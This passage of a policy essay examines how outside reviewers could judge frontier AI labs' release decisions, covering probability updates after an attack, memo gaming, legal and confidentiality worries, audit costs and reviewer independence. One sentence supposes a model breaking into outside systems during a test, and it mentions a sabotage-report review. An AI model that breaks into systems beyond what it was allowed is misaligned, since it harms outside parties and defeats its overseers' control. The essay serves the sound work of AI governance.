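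Suppose a serious attack would cost $1 billion. Halving the risk would then be worth $20 million, so the lab should have waited unless the delay would have cost more than that. The cost of delay includes the cost to defenders who would get the model later. The memo contains no such estimate. The reviewers conclude that the lab tested its model well but had no good grounds for rejecting the delay.

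The reviewers then learn that criminals shut down a chain of hospitals in the fourth month. Before anyone knows how the criminals got past the safeguards, the attack raises the probability that split requests worked from 25% to 2.5/4, or about 63%. The lab should use that figure when it decides what to do next. The higher probability doesn't make the original decision any worse, because the reviewers had already counted the 25% chance against it.

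In the other version, the criminals make a mistake and the year passes without a serious attack. The probability that split requests worked falls only from 25% to about 23%, so a year without one is almost no evidence that the lab was right to skip the test. The verdict should be the same as before. But without random sampling, probably nobody would have reviewed this version.

An investigation after the attack could justify changing the verdict. If it found that staff had secretly tried split requests before launch and succeeded, the lab's conduct would look much worse, because the record had left out something the lab knew. If the criminals had used a method nobody could have anticipated, the verdict would stay the same.

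### Objections to keeping such a record

Staff who know that outsiders will read a memo may write it to impress them. They may also learn which phrases reviewers like, much as people who are judged on their process can keep following a rule after it has stopped being useful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* tries to limit this by asking for specific facts, such as whether someone independent checked the answer key. Reviewers can also compare the memo with messages and test logs from the same week, and interview the people who disagreed. Some polishing will survive these checks, so the forecasts are especially valuable, because a lab can't improve its forecasting score with better writing.

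Candor could also hurt a company in court, because evidence that it knew of a possible harm and did not respond appropriately may help establish negligence, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Employees may hold back for this reason, or because they fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements. Suggested remedies include anonymous reporting, private interviews and clear explanations of what employees may disclose. Anthropic already lets staff anonymously report possible violations of its policy and promises to document what it finds, but an employee could object to a risky release that doesn't violate the policy.

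Legislators could go further by protecting near-miss reports, as aviation does. Protecting the decision memo from courts would be a mistake, because victims would lose the best evidence of whether the lab took proper care. A good memo could also help a careful lab defend itself against a claim of negligence.

Some details are too dangerous or commercially valuable to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a lab omit them if the lab gives them to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in its report. Delaney and colleagues would put information about defenses against disloyal employees in a confidential annex for regulators. In its October 2025 review, METR compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's sabotage report and confirmed that the public version accurately marked what was missing, so readers still had to trust METR but no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone.

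Sharing secrets with reviewers creates risks too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. It describes an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Labs can reduce these risks by having reviewers read sensitive files on site and tracking which files they open.

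Cost is a weaker objection for the largest labs. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Those sums could burden a small company. Labs can save effort by writing long records only for large increases in capability or risk, as Delaney and colleagues recommend for their reports.

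Delay is a harder problem. Writing the memo should take little time if the lab has already done the thinking, but an outside review could take weeks. Reviewing after launch avoids the delay but could let a bad release go ahead. For most releases, a sealed record and a later review seem enough. The release of a model that could help cause a catastrophe should wait until the review is done.

Reviewers may depend on the labs they judge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits, which found that developers often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication. Paying the same fee whatever the findings helps only partly, because the reviewer may still hope for more work from the lab. Proposed remedies include paying reviewers from a common fund, having a regulator rotate them among companies, and giving them a legal right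 to publish criticism. These would probably work better than a promise of independence, but few organizations can review the most advanced models, so a regulator would have few reviewers to rotate.

The most serious objection is that a lab can follow a good process and still misunderstand the risk. It might keep an excellent record of its work against criminal hackers when the real danger is that the model breaks into outside systems during a test. Every threshold and forecast would then concern the wrong problem. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which auditors correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

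A written record at least lets outsiders see which dangers the lab considered. Reviewers should list the dangers themselves before reading the lab's list, so they are less likely to copy its omissions. Surprising near misses and a run of bad forecasts could also reveal a mistaken assumption before it causes serious harm. But if the lab and its reviewers share the same mistake and nothing unusual happens, they could all judge a dangerous release to be sound.
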